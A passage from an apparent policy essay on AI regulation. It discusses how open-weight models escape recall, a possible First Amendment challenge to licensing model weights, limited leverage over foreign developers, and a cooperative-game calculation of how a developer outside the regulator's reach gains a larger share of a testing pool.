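Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the files that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The EU Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A regulator can order a company to stop selling access to a model, but it can't recall copies already on other people's computers, so the pool would have to test open-weight models before publication. In the United States, a rule requiring models to pass those tests before publication could face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights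 count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

A regulator has leverage over foreign developers that want to sell in its market. A Chinese company that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Europe has little to lose from a European fine. The United States could threaten to cut off its supply of advanced chips, but a threat only works if the company can avoid the punishment by cooperating. Amodei wants to block all chip shipments to China and Chinese companies' remote access to data centers. If the United States did that, it could no longer offer access to chips as a reward for joining the pool.

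A developer that the regulator can't charge also gets a better deal inside the pool. Suppose C is foreign and only A and B would have to pay for leaving. Let t be the charge on each. A and B would pay 2t if they left together, but either of them would pay only t if it left with C. The three conditions for a stable division become:

a + b ≥ 18 − 2t
a + c ≥ 18 − t
b + c ≥ 18 − t

Adding them shows that t must be at least $1.5 million, compared with $1 million when the regulator can charge all three. At $1.5 million, the only stable division gives C $9 million and A and B $7.5 million each, so the two developers that obey the regulator each give up $0.5 million of an equal share to C, which doesn't have to obey. Raising the charge to $2 million would make the equal split stable again. The regulator could also try to reach C indirectly by charging the cloud companies that host its models, but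 this wouldn't affect users who run the models on their own machines.
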